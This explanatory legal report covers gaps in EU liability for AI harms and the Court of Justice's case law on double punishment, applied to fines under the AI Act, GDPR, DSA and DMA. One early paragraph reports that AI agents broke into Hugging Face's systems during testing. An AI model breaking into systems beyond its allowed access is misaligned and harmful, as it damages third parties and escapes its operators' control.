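The gap in coverage for financial losses is large because AI agents can now spend and invest money for their users. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using contracts to exclude liability for injury, but it does not affect contract terms about purely financial losses. Customers have to challenge those terms under other rules, such as consumer law.

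The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these claims. The Commission put it forward in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would have applied when an AI provider or user was at fault and caused any harm that national law recognises, including breaches of privacy. Victims could have asked courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and under certain conditions courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. Without the directive, the rejected applicant depends on national rules of proof.

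In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act can prevent harm and punish breaches, but it doesn't provide compensation for people who are harmed.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the dispute now extends to harm during testing, before a product goes on sale. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new Product Liability Directive would be little help to a victim like Hugging Face, because it lets only natural persons claim for their losses. Even an injured individual's claim would fail if the developer proved that it had neither placed the system on the market nor put it into service.

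## When may a firm be punished twice for the same facts?

EU law restricts a second punishment for the same facts but does not ban it completely. Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people and companies from being tried or punished again for an offence after a final conviction or acquittal anywhere in the EU. Article 52(1) allows limits on this right if they are set out in law, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

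Article 50 can prevent a second fine only if both penalties are criminal in nature, one case has ended in a final decision, and both cases concern the same firm and the same facts. If all these conditions are met, the court then asks whether Article 52(1) justifies the second punishment anyway.

In most of the leading cases, national courts referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Court explains the law and often indicates how it would apply to the case, but the national court makes the final decision. Firms can rely on Article 50 directly, and in *Garlsson Real Estate* (2018) the Court held that national courts must, if necessary, refuse to apply a national law that conflicts with that article.

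### When a fine counts as criminal

Article 50 covers only criminal proceedings, whereas most fines on companies come from regulators. A country can't avoid the rule by calling a fine "administrative", though. The Court of Justice uses three criteria, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg developed in *Engel* (1976), a case about discipline in the Dutch army:

1. how national law classifies the offence;
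2. the nature of the offence, and above all whether the penalty is meant to punish;
3. how severe the penalty could be.

The Court of Justice adopted these criteria in *Bonda* (2012). A Polish farmer had lost farm subsidies for giving false information about his land. The Court held that this loss was not a criminal penalty, so prosecutors could still charge him with fraud.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Criminal proceedings against Luca Menci* (*Menci*, 2018). Luca Menci, an Italian sole trader, had failed to pay about €282,500 of value added tax (VAT) for 2011. The tax authority demanded the tax and added a penalty of 30%, or €84,748.74. Italian law classed this penalty as administrative, but the Court considered it criminal because it came on top of the tax and punished late payment. A penalty meant to punish is criminal even if it is also meant to deter, whereas a measure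 that only repairs the damage is not.

Governments sometimes argue that a fine merely takes back what the firm gained. In *Volkswagen Group Italia and Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (*Volkswagen*, 2023), the Italian government said that a €5 million fine on the carmaker served to remove an unfair competitive advantage. Italy's competition and consumer authority had imposed the fine in 2016 for selling diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and for advertising them as clean.

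The Court was not persuaded, because the Italian law did not mention this aim and made the fine depend on the gravity and length of the breach. The limits on the fine also made little sense if the aim was to recover gains. A firm that gained €50 million would keep most of it, since the maximum fine was €5 million, and the €50,000 minimum for certain practices could exceed a small firm's gains.

Severity depends on the highest penalty the law allows, not on the fine the authority imposed. The Court considered a maximum of €5 million severe, and the maximum fines under the EU's digital laws easily exceed that.

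Measures other than fines can count as criminal penalties. In *MV – 98* (2023), Bulgarian authorities had fined a shop for an unrecorded sale and sealed its premises, and the Court treated both measures as criminal. The Court considered the same combination of penalties again in *Beach and bar management* (2025).

### When a decision is final

Two authorities may investigate the same conduct at the same time, because Article 50 does not apply until one of the cases has ended in a final decision. That decision must follow an assessment of the merits, meaning whether the firm committed the offence.

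It does not matter how the decision became final. In June 2018, German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion over the same software. Volkswagen paid and waived its right to appeal, which made the decision final at once. The Court of Justice had already treated an out-of-court settlement with a prosecutor as final in *Gözütok and Brügge* (2003), one of several early cases listed in Kapural's *Ne Bis In Idem in Competition Law*. In *Miraglia* (2005), by contrast, the Court held that a prosecutor's decision to drop a case without examining the merits did not prevent a later prosecution elsewhere.

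An acquittal protects a firm from further penalties for the same facts, just as a conviction does. But a firm may get no protection if its penalty is annulled without a ruling on whether it broke the rules, as *Engie România* (2025) shows. Romania's energy and consumer protection authorities had both penalised Engie, a gas supplier, for not being open with customers about a price change. According to *CJEU Case C-205/23 / Judgment* (2025), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the case file suggested that Romanian courts had annulled the consumer authority's penalty because that authority had no power to impose it. If so, nobody had finally decided whether Engie broke the rules, and Article 50 did not protect it from the energy regulator's penalty.

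The order in which decisions become final matters more than the order in which they are made. Italy fined Volkswagen almost two years before Germany did, but Volkswagen was still challenging the Italian fine in court when it accepted the German one. The Court of Justice held that once a decision is final, Article 50 prevents authorities from continuing an existing case on the same facts as well as from starting a new one. The later German decision could therefore threaten the earlier Italian fine.

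This gives firms some influence over which penalty stands. The European Commission warned the Court that a firm might seek a conviction in one country solely to protect itself in another. The Court found no sign of this in Volkswagen's case, since the company had accepted a fine 200 times as large as the one it was contesting.

### The same firm

Article 50 protects only a person or company that has already faced a final decision. In *Orsi and Baldetti* (Court of Justice, 2017), the Italian tax authority had penalised two companies for unpaid VAT, and prosecutors then charged the men who ran them. The Court held that the men could not rely on Article 50, because the tax authority had penalised only the companies. Authorities can therefore punish both a company and its director for the same conduct.

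Corporate groups raise a similar problem. Germany fined only the parent company, Volkswagen AG, whereas Italy fined the parent and its Italian subsidiary jointly. The Court held that the parent could still rely on the German decision, but did not say whether the subsidiary could too.

### The same facts

The facts are the same if they involve the same offender and are "inextricably linked together in time and space", as the Court of Justice put it in *bpost* (2022). They must be identical, not merely similar.

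Suppose a factory runs a broken filter for a month and pollutes a river. An environmental fine and a water-safety fine for that month's pollution would concern the same facts. If another filter broke a year later, a fine for the new pollution would concern only similar facts, so Article 50 would not prevent it.

Two cases can concern the same facts even if the law classifies the offences differently. In *Menci*, prosecutors had to prove intent and the tax authority did not, but both cases concerned the same unpaid VAT. The Court applied the same principle to terrorism in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union reaffirms ne bis in idem principle*. A French court had sentenced a leader of the Basque separatist group ETA to 20 years in prison. The Court held that another EU country could not prosecute someone for an act that had already led to a conviction,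 even if that country classified the act as a different offence.

Competition law used to have a narrower rule. In *Toshiba* (2012), the Court held that *ne bis in idem* applied only if the offender, the facts and the protected legal interest (the social good the law protects) were all the same. The Commission had fined the members of an international cartel, and the Czech competition authority then fined them as well. The Court held that the Czech fines did not infringe *ne bis in idem*, because the Commission had not punished the effects the cartel had on Czech territory before the Czech Republic joined the EU.

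The Brussels court that referred *bpost* explained that the extra requirement helped keep competition law effective. If the same facts were enough to bar a second penalty, a small fine from a postal or telecoms regulator might prevent a much larger competition fine. The requirement avoided this because the two laws protect different interests.

The Court of Justice abandoned the requirement on 22 March 2022, in *bpost* and *Nordzucker*. It held that the protection of Article 50 cannot vary from one field of EU law to another unless EU law provides otherwise. The purpose of each law still matters, but only when a court decides whether a second punishment is justified.

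### When the same conduct affects two countries

*Nordzucker* also shows how one agreement can count as two sets of facts. The German sugar producers Nordzucker and Südzucker had agreed to stay out of each other's markets. Kapural reports that Germany's competition authority fined Südzucker €195.5 million in 2014. The German decision mentioned a telephone call in which the two firms had discussed the Austrian market. When Austria's competition authority pursued the two firms over sales in Austria, a Vienna court dismissed the case because it thought Germany had already punished the agreement made in that call.

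The Court of Justice ruled that a second country may fine a firm for effects on its own territory unless the first decision already rested on a finding about those effects, according to the Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *ECJ judgment on application of the non bis in idem principle published*. Mentioning the call was therefore not enough to rule out a second fine. The Austrian Supreme Court had to decide whether Germany had punished the harm in Austria or only referred to it as evidence.

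An authority can avoid many Article 50 disputes by limiting its decision to effects in its own country. This makes the right not to be punished twice less useful to companies that sell the same product across the EU, because one decision by a company can affect customers in 27 countries, and each may be able to punish the effects on its own market.

The Court was stricter about cases that cover the same territory. When two authorities apply the EU ban on cartels to the same facts, they pursue the same aim, so the second punishment can't be justified. The Court also held that Article 50 covers proceedings whose only possible outcome is a declaration that the firm broke the law. This mattered to Nordzucker, which had cooperated with the Austrian authority and faced no fine there.

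### The conditions for a second punishment

If both cases concern the same firm and the same facts, the second punishment limits the firm's right under Article 50 and must be justified under Article 52(1). The table lists the conditions that the Court of Justice has derived from Article 52(1).

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Basis in law | Legislation allows each authority to act |
| Essence of the right | The punishments rest on different laws and do not pursue the same objective |
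| Complementary aims | Each case serves a legitimate public aim and addresses a different aspect of the conduct |
| Foreseeability | Clear and precise rules let the firm predict which conduct could lead to two punishments |
| Coordination | The authorities coordinate their cases, which limits the extra burden on the firm |
| Closeness in time | The cases run in parallel or follow each other closely |
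| Proportionate total | The second authority takes the first penalty into account, and the total matches the seriousness of the offence |

The first three conditions are usually easy to meet when the penalties come from different laws. Most of the argument is about foreseeability, coordination and the total penalty.

### Why Italy could prosecute Menci

After Luca Menci's tax penalty became final, prosecutors charged him with a crime for the same unpaid VAT. He faced between six months and two years in prison.

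The Court of Justice accepted that Italy could, in principle, impose both a standard penalty and a criminal penalty for the same late VAT payment. A country may want to punish every late payment and reserve harsher criminal penalties for serious cases. Italian law allowed prosecution only of people who owed more than €50,000 of VAT for a tax year, so taxpayers could tell when they risked both punishments.

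Italian law also limited the total punishment. Once a criminal court had convicted someone, the state could no longer enforce the administrative penalty. If the taxpayer had already paid the debt and the penalty voluntarily, the criminal court had to treat this as a mitigating factor. The Court left it to the Italian judge to check that the combined burden on Menci was not excessive.

### Why a second penalty failed in Garlsson

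On the same day, the Court reached a different result on another Italian law. Stefano Ricucci, a businessman, had manipulated the share price of the publisher RCS MediaGroup. In 2007, Italy's financial markets regulator, Consob, fined him and two companies a total of €10.2 million, which an appeal court later reduced to €5 million. Meanwhile, a criminal court in Rome had sentenced him to four and a half years in prison under a plea agreement. The sentence was later reduced to three years and then cancelled by a pardon.

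The criminal judgment became final while the dispute over the fine continued, so the Court of Justice had to decide whether the regulator's case could go on. It accepted that protecting financial markets could justify two punishments. But Italian criminal law already covered serious market manipulation and allowed both prison and a fine in the same range as the regulator's. If the conviction was enough to punish the offence effectively and deter others, continuing the regulator's case went beyond what was necessary.

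Italy had a rule to limit the total, but it only offset one fine against another, so a person who received a prison sentence and an administrative fine got no reduction. The pardon did not change the result, because Article 50 protects anyone with a final conviction, whether or not they serve the sentence.

Oppers and Wahl (2018), in *CJEU*, note that the Court's concern was how Italy's administrative and criminal penalties worked together, not Italy's choice to have both. In *Menci*, a criminal case could add something to a routine penalty for late payment. In *Garlsson*, the more serious punishment had become final first, and the fine seemed to add little except a heavier burden.

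A final acquittal can make a second case even harder to justify. The Court's press release *The ne bis in idem principle may be limited* (2018) describes two other men whom Consob had fined for insider dealing. A criminal court found that insider dealing had not been established. The Court of Justice held that continuing to seek a fine for the same conduct after such a judgment clearly went beyond what was necessary.

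### Two regulators and one price list

In *bpost*, two Belgian regulators imposed the penalties. The postal company bpost gave discounts to customers who sent a lot of mail. In 2010, it changed how it calculated the discounts for consolidators, firms that collect and prepare mail for several senders. It based the discount on how much each sender posted, so consolidators could no longer earn a larger one by combining their clients' mail.

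The postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in July 2011 for discounts that treated consolidators unfairly compared with direct customers. In December 2012, the competition authority fined bpost €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position, an amount that took the earlier fine into account. A Brussels court annulled the postal fine in 2016 because the discounts were not discriminatory, and bpost argued that this final acquittal protected it from the competition fine.

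The Court of Justice held that Article 50 could apply but that the competition fine might still be justified. Belgium could legitimately use postal law to open the market to competitors and competition law to stop dominant firms from distorting it.

The authorities had worked at least partly in parallel and reached their decisions about 17 months apart, which the Court considered close enough given how complex competition investigations are. A Belgian law on cooperation between the authorities could ensure suitable coordination, but the Brussels court had to check whether they had actually cooperated. The second fine was much larger, but that alone did not make it disproportionate.

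bpost's acquittal gave it less protection than the insider-dealing acquittal gave the two Italians. A likely reason is that the Italian court had rejected the very accusation that the regulator wanted to punish. The Belgian court had rejected only the claim of discrimination, whereas the competition authority's case was that the discounts kept rivals out of the market.

### Two countries that did not coordinate

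The two fines on Volkswagen differed greatly in size. Only €5 million of Germany's €1 billion fine was meant to punish the company for negligently failing to supervise the software's development, and the other €995 million was meant to take away its profits from the fraud. The software was in 10.7 million cars worldwide, about 700,000 of them in Italy.

It was not clear that the two countries had punished the same facts. The Court of Justice observed that poor supervision in Germany differed from selling and advertising cars in Italy. But the German prosecutors had counted sales in other EU countries, including Italy, when they calculated the €995 million. They had also said that installing the software, obtaining approval for the cars, and promoting and selling them were inextricably linked. The Court left Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, to decide whether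 the facts were the same.

If the facts were the same, the Italian fine could stand only if it met the conditions for a second punishment. The Court did not consider the total excessive, because the Italian fine was only 0.5% of the German one, which Volkswagen had accepted. This comparison favoured Italy, because each country had imposed €5 million as actual punishment. If only those amounts are counted, the Italian fine doubled the punishment.

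The Court was lenient about foreseeability too. Although nobody had identified a German or Italian rule that specifically provided for punishment in both countries, the Court saw no reason why Volkswagen could not have predicted proceedings in at least two countries. On this approach, a firm must have clear warning that its conduct is illegal under each law, but not necessarily that authorities may combine the penalties.

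A bigger obstacle was that the authorities had not coordinated. The two cases had run in parallel for some months, and the German prosecutors apparently knew about the Italian fine when they made their decision. They had contacted Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, to avoid duplicate criminal cases, but the Italian consumer authority did not take part. The German prosecutors did not belong to the EU network for consumer authorities.

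Italy argued that none of this should matter as long as the total penalty was not clearly disproportionate. The Court rejected this argument, accepting that coordination is harder for authorities in different countries but not that the difficulty excuses them from coordinating. If the Council of State found that the facts were the same, the Court's reasoning pointed towards annulling the Italian fine, even though it was small compared with the German one.

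### The Strasbourg court's approach

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Protocol No. 7 to that Convention contains its own right not to be tried or punished twice. The Charter requires EU courts to give any right it shares with the Convention the same meaning and scope.

In *Sergey Zolotukhin v Russia* (2009), the Strasbourg court decided that two offences are the same if they arise from the same facts, whatever the law calls them. This made it harder for countries to combine administrative and criminal penalties. *A and B v Norway* (2016) made it easier again. Two Norwegians had received both tax penalties and criminal punishments for the same tax offence. According to Kapural, the Norwegian courts reasoned that the cases had run in parallel, rested on the same facts and were closely connected.

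The Strasbourg court found no violation. It held that a second set of proceedings does not amount to a second trial if it is closely enough connected to the first in substance and time. The state may divide its response between two authorities as long as the parts form a coherent whole.

The Court of Justice borrowed much of this language in *bpost* but used it at a different step of the analysis. The European Court of Human Rights treats closely connected cases as one, so there is no second punishment to justify, whereas the Court of Justice still counts two punishments and uses the close connection to help justify the second. Davio and Gambardella (2022), in *Greater Coherence for the Ne Bis in Idem Principle, at Last*, consider this mainly a difference of method, because the two courts look at similar factors and can reach the same result.

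A larger practical difference is that the Strasbourg right applies only to proceedings within one country, whereas Article 50 applies across the EU. Volkswagen therefore could not have used the Strasbourg right to challenge an Italian fine on the basis of a German one.

### Engie România and the rulings since 2024

The Court has kept the same conditions in its recent rulings. In *Engie România*, the energy regulator and the consumer authority had acted under two national laws implementing EU directives on natural gas and on unfair commercial practices. FRA reports that the Court allowed two criminal penalties for the same facts if the rules were clear and ensured coordination, the authorities coordinated closely enough in practice, the cases were close in time, and the penalties matched the seriousness of the offences.

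The Court also accepted that the energy regulator could require Engie to charge the prices in its original contracts. Selling gas below the current market price for months might cost a supplier more than either fine.

Wahl (2025), in *ECJ*, sees the ruling as consolidating the case law on administrative penalties. It confirms that the *bpost* test also applies outside competition cases, when two ordinary regulators enforce overlapping EU rules. Most of the EU's digital laws work this way.

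### Has the Court protected the right or emptied it?

Davio and Gambardella welcome the 2022 rulings for creating a single version of the right not to be punished twice, where there had been several. National judges no longer have to decide whether a case belongs to competition law before they know what "the same offence" means, and they no longer need separate definitions for cases where two fields of law overlap.

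Critics object that the Court gives firms broad protection and then lets authorities take it away. Michal Bobek argued this in *bpost* as Advocate General, advising the Court before it ruled. "Article 50 of the Charter is a bar," he wrote. In his view, it should stop a second case from starting, so a firm must be able to tell in advance whether it applies. A test that depends on how well two authorities coordinated doesn't allow that, because nobody knows the result until both cases are well under way. The Court conceded in *bpost* that a full assessment is possible only afterwards.

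Błachnio-Parzych (2021), in *Gloss to the Judgement of the Court of Justice*, disputes the Court's claim in *Menci* that its approach is consistent with the Convention. The wording of Protocol No. 7 gives this criticism some support. The protocol lets states reopen a case in limited circumstances, such as when new evidence appears, but it has no general clause like Article 52(1) that allows other limits. States can't suspend the right even in wartime. The Court of Justice held in *Menci* that the protection its conditions provide does not conflict with *A and B v Norway*, but this answers the objection only if the Strasbourg court was right to relax the rule.

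Bobek's alternative would have made the right stronger but narrower. He wanted to extend the old competition-law rule to every field, so that Article 50 would apply only if both laws protected the same legal interest. When it applied, the second case could not start. If the interests differed, the authorities could bring both cases without meeting Article 50's conditions on coordination or the total penalty. Under this test, bpost would probably have lost at once, because Bobek thought that postal law and competition law protected different interests.

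When a firm faces fines under several laws with different aims, the Court's approach therefore protects it better against a high total. The second authority has to coordinate with the first and take the first penalty into account, which Bobek's version of Article 50 would not require. When two laws have the same aim, the Court's approach also tends to prevent a second punishment, as *Nordzucker* shows.

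The criticism is stronger when it concerns the burden of the proceedings themselves. A firm may spend years defending a second case before a court decides that the case should never have continued. bpost received its competition fine in 2012, and ten years later the Brussels courts still had to decide whether the fine was lawful. Even a firm that eventually wins must pay lawyers, disclose documents and operate under the threat of a large fine in the meantime.

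Some of the Court's conditions are also easier to meet than others. *Volkswagen* suggests that foreseeability is easy to satisfy, and a small second fine will rarely look excessive next to a very large first one. Coordination is harder to show after the fact, because the authorities must have worked together while the cases were open. A regulator that wants its fine upheld therefore has good reason to contact the other authorities before it knows whether any of them will reach a final decision first.

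## How does the double-punishment test apply to the EU's digital laws?

The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether authorities can fine a firm under both the AI Act and another digital law for the same failure. Its rulings on postal discounts, sugar and diesel cars allow reasonable predictions, but the result will often depend on how each authority words its decision.

Fines under all four laws will almost certainly count as criminal, because they are meant to punish and their maximums are high. Tielemans, in *Sanctions under EU GDPR and recent data regulations*, expected this before the EU had adopted the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. Tielemans thought firms might easily show that two cases concerned the same facts, but could struggle to point to a final decision, because the cases may run in parallel. Appealing against the first fine also delays the final decision that would protect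 a firm from a second.

### The biased hiring tool under the AI Act and the GDPR

Suppose the hiring tool goes on sale in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. A data protection authority fines the software company €6 million, and the company accepts the fine. The market surveillance authority then wants to fine the same company €4 million under the AI Act.

The two authorities are pursuing the same company, so the dispute is about whether their cases concern the same facts. The company gathered health data without a legal basis, trained the tool on skewed hiring decisions, and never examined how the tool might affect applicants.

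The company's best argument concerns the missing assessment, because it breached both laws by failing to look into the same risks. The other two failures are easier to separate. Gathering health data illegally is mainly a GDPR matter, and using unrepresentative training data is mainly an AI Act matter. The company could reply that both were part of one development project, but that may not be enough to link them "inextricably". The market surveillance authority can therefore protect its fine by basing it on the training data alone.

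If the facts are the same, the authority has to show that the two laws have complementary aims. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as product safety regulation with some concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects fundamental rights over personal data. On that view, a penalty under the AI Act punishes the sale of an unsafe product, and a penalty under the GDPR punishes the misuse of people's data.

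This distinction is less convincing for bias. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, and its rules on training data protect applicants from much the same unfairness as the GDPR's duty to process data fairly. If both authorities fine the company for treating disabled applicants unfairly, a court might conclude that both fines pursue the same aim, which *Nordzucker* does not allow.

The foreseeability requirement should be easy to meet. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and Article 99(7) of the AI Act expressly provides for cases where another authority has already fined the firm for the same act under another law.

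The 2026 amendments also require market surveillance authorities and the bodies that protect fundamental rights to cooperate closely and exchange information where necessary. A data protection authority can ask for the documents that the company had to keep under the AI Act. But *bpost* and *Volkswagen* suggest that a court will check whether the authorities actually worked together, not just whether the law required them to.

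Finally, the market surveillance authority must consider the €6 million fine when it sets its own. It doesn't have to subtract anything, but it should be able to explain why a total of €10 million matches the seriousness of what the company did. A court would probably uphold the second fine if the authorities had cooperated and the fine was for the skewed training data. The fine would be much more vulnerable to challenge if it was only for the missing assessment.

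### When the software company and the employer are separate

Article 50 protects only a company that has already faced a final decision, so whether it applies depends on who built the tool and who used it.

| Who builds and uses the tool | Whom authorities can fine | Protection under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| An employer builds its own tool | The employer, under both laws | The employer can use its first fine against the second if the facts are the same |
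| A software company sells the tool to an unrelated employer | Each company, for its own breaches of both laws | Neither company can use the other's fine |
| A software company supplies its parent company | Each company, for its own breaches of both laws | Unclear, because *Volkswagen* did not settle whether a fine on a parent protects its subsidiary |

The GDPR also divides responsibility between the companies. An employer normally decides why and how to screen its applicants, so it is responsible for the impact assessment of that screening. The software company is responsible for the health data it gathers for its own purposes.

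Suppose a data protection authority fines an unrelated employer €500,000 for screening applicants without an impact assessment. The software company can't use that fine to resist an AI Act fine. Article 99(7) does not help the company either, because it covers only earlier fines on the same operator.

If the software company's group also built the underlying language model, four authorities could investigate one biased tool: the AI Office, a national market surveillance authority and two data protection authorities, one for each company. Each company would face only two of them. An employer can also take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on the tool, which makes it liable for more breaches.

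### Which laws make authorities count earlier fines?

The AI Act has the most explicit rule on earlier fines, but it applies only to AI systems. The DSA and the DMA deal with earlier fines in their preambles, which guide courts but don't create duties by themselves.

| Law | Where the rule is | Which earlier fines it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for AI systems | Article 99(7)(b) and (c) | Fines from other market surveillance authorities for the same infringement, and from other authorities under other laws for the same act or omission |
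| AI Act, for general-purpose models | No specific rule | None named |
| DSA | Preamble | Final fines under other EU or national rules for the same facts |
| DMA | Recital 86 | Final fines under other EU or national rules for the same facts |
| GDPR | No specific rule for fines under other laws | None named, but an authority can consider any other mitigating factor |

According to the part of the AI Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 168*, EU countries must respect *ne bis in idem* when they enforce the Act. Article 99(7) goes further. In the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, it covers fines that other authorities have "already applied", even if those fines are not final. A market surveillance authority may therefore have to consider a GDPR fine that is still under appeal, even though Article 50 of the EU Charter does not yet protect the firm.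 But it has to do so only "as appropriate", and the Act contains no formula for reducing the new fine.

The GDPR has no matching rule. Its preamble mentions *ne bis in idem* only where a country combines criminal penalties with administrative ones. If the market surveillance authority had fined the hiring-software company first, the GDPR would not specifically have required the data protection authority to take that fine into account. The Charter would still have required this if the first fine was final and the facts were the same. The order of the two cases therefore matters most when the first fine is under appeal or the facts only partly overlap.

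Article 101, on general-purpose models, has a similar gap. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists the factors for setting a fine as the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, appropriateness and the developer's commitments. The matching part of the preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, mentions proportionality but not *ne bis in idem*. The Commission still can't ignore an earlier fine when Article 50 of the Charter applies, because the Charter binds EU institutions directly. If the earlier fine is not final, the developer can rely only on the general principle of proportionality.

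The gap also affects companies that build both a model and a product. Suppose the Commission fines a developer under Article 101 for failing to evaluate a model's risks, and the AI Office then fines it for a chatbot built on that model. Article 99(7) applies to the AI Office with any necessary adjustments. Read literally, point (b) covers only fines from other market surveillance authorities, and point (c) covers only fines from other authorities under other laws. Neither point applies here because the Article 101 fine came from the same institution under the same law. The AI Office could still count that fine as a mitigating factor under point (e), but the developer would have to argue for it.

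### The AI Act and the DSA

The very large social network whose image generator makes fake nude pictures of real people can breach both the AI Act and the DSA. The two breaches overlap more than those in the hiring example, because both consist of launching the same feature without the same safeguards. The Commission could try to separate them by punishing the making of the images under the AI Act and their spread under the DSA. This would work best if the DSA decision was about what happened after the launch, such as the network's recommendation system continuing to show the pictures to more users.

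The preamble to the 2026 amendments discusses the overlap between the AI Act and the DSA, which makes fines under both laws easier to foresee. Authorities enforcing the two laws should take earlier final fines into account and exchange views regularly. The Commission should start from the risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires, and its DSA staff may ask the AI Office for an opinion. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards.

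The same preamble makes coordination harder by letting authorities use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the firm agrees. If the firm refuses, the Commission may have to request the same documents twice. The firm could complain about the extra burden, but a court might not have much sympathy.

Making such images can also be a crime under national law, which may lead to a further penalty. The AI Act's ban does not prevent a prosecution, but EU countries must respect *ne bis in idem* if they punish the same conduct both under criminal law and with the Act's criminal-type penalties.

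### The DSA and the GDPR

Suppose the social network uses AI to infer from posts which users are ill, and then sells advertisers access to that group. The DSA bans advertising based on this kind of profiling, and the GDPR restricts the use of health data.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that the DSA's ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis and exception under the GDPR. Users' explicit consent could therefore make the processing legal under the GDPR, but the advertising would still be illegal under the DSA. If the platform never asked for consent, one advertising campaign breaches both laws.

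The facts and aims of the two cases would be very hard to separate. The EDPB describes the DSA's ban as complementing the GDPR's restrictions, but that does not settle what a second fine would add. The Commission could argue that the DSA fine punishes a very large platform for creating a risk to society, while the GDPR fine punishes it for violating each user's rights. The platform could reply that both rules exist to stop companies from exploiting sensitive data. Of the examples here, this second fine looks the most open to challenge.

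A missing risk assessment is a less extreme case. The EDPB considers that if a very large platform's service creates systemic risks, the GDPR is likely to require an impact assessment as well as the DSA's risk assessment. A platform that does neither has arguably committed a single omission, but the DSA assessment covers wider effects, such as the spread of illegal content.

### The DMA and the GDPR

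Suppose a gatekeeper combines data from its social network and messaging service without users' consent, and trains an AI model on the combined data. The DMA uses the GDPR's definition of consent, so a case under either law would depend on whether users validly agreed to the same use of the same data.

The aims are easier to tell apart. Tielemans suggests that an authority could defend two fines by arguing that the GDPR protects personal data while the DMA prevents distortion of competition. The combined data may help the gatekeeper build a model that its rivals can't match, which harms them even if no user objects. The case resembles *bpost*, in which the Court accepted that two laws could address different effects of one pricing policy.

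Coordination is harder than in the DSA example if the Commission handles the DMA case and a national data protection authority handles the GDPR one. Under Recital 86 of the DMA, the Commission should count a final GDPR fine towards the total penalty, but the GDPR has no similar provision for data protection authorities to count a DMA fine.

### The duty to consult

Authorities' duty to consult each other predates the new guidelines. In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from requiring Facebook users to let it combine their data from other services and websites. It did so partly because it found that Meta's terms breached the GDPR, which it does not enforce.

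In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to find that a company breached the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. But the authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it can't contradict that ruling on the GDPR, although it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it has doubts, or a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority and, where appropriate, wait for its decision. It may continue its own investigation if the data protection authority raises no objection or does not reply within a reasonable time.

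The Bundeskartellamt had not fined Meta, and the Court based these duties on the principle of sincere cooperation between authorities rather than on Article 50. The duties are still useful in a dispute about double punishment, because an authority that follows them will have letters and replies to show a court, unlike the Italian and German authorities in *Volkswagen*.

The EDPB applies the same principle to the DSA in its final guidelines of September 2026. It says that an authority should consult its counterpart when examining whether conduct complies with a law the counterpart enforces, partly to avoid "risks related to ne bis in idem". In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) notes that public authorities had asked for ways to avoid conflicting enforcement. Several respondents also complained that the EDPB had not cooperated enough with the board of national DSA coordinators,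 and the two boards then met.

Guidelines on the DMA are less advanced. According to *DMA and GDPR*, a notice from Croatia's data protection authority (AZOP), the Commission and the EDPB published a joint draft for consultation in October 2025 and will both adopt the final text. The EDPB's chair still called the guidelines a draft in a letter of 5 May 2026.

Talus's (2026) letter also shows how authorities can consult each other before anyone faces a fine. The Commission was deciding how Google's parent, Alphabet, must share search data with rival search engines under the DMA, and asked the EDPB for comments. The EDPB replied in less than three weeks that the GDPR still applies in full to the sharing of personal data, and warned that the proposed measures might not make data anonymous in other circumstances. Such consultation makes it less likely that one authority will punish a company for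 obeying another.

The EDPB and the AI Office are preparing joint guidelines for the AI Act. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a first draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. They do not appear to have published a draft as of early December.

### When the Commission enforces several laws itself

The Commission enforces the DMA and parts of the DSA and the AI Act, so it would struggle to excuse a lack of coordination between its own departments. It could also decide two cases on the same day, so that neither fine would be final when it imposed the other.

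That would not remove the problem. Suppose the Commission fines the social network €300 million under the DSA and €900 million under the AI Act for the same image generator. The company accepts the smaller fine and challenges the larger one. Once the deadline for appealing the DSA fine has passed, that fine is final, and the company can rely on Article 50 in its challenge to the AI Act fine. The EU courts would then have to decide whether the AI Act fine was justified, and they could reduce it instead of cancelling it. Volkswagen was in a similar position, except that it had accepted the larger fine.

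A company that ends its AI Office case by offering commitments may get less protection from a second punishment, because the Office does not decide whether the company broke the law. The Court held in *Gasorba* (2017) that a similar decision in competition law does not certify that the company's conduct is legal. So a commitment decision under the AI Act would probably not count as an acquittal, and another authority could still fine the company for the same facts.

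If the AI Office instead closes a case because it finds no grounds for action, the company has a better argument, provided the Office examined the merits. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission reopen a closed case, for example if the closure relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. This would make it harder for a developer to present the closure as final.

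### Ten years to impose a fine

In October 2026, the Commission published a draft regulation under which six kinds of investigative step would restart the AI Office's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt it before the end of the year.

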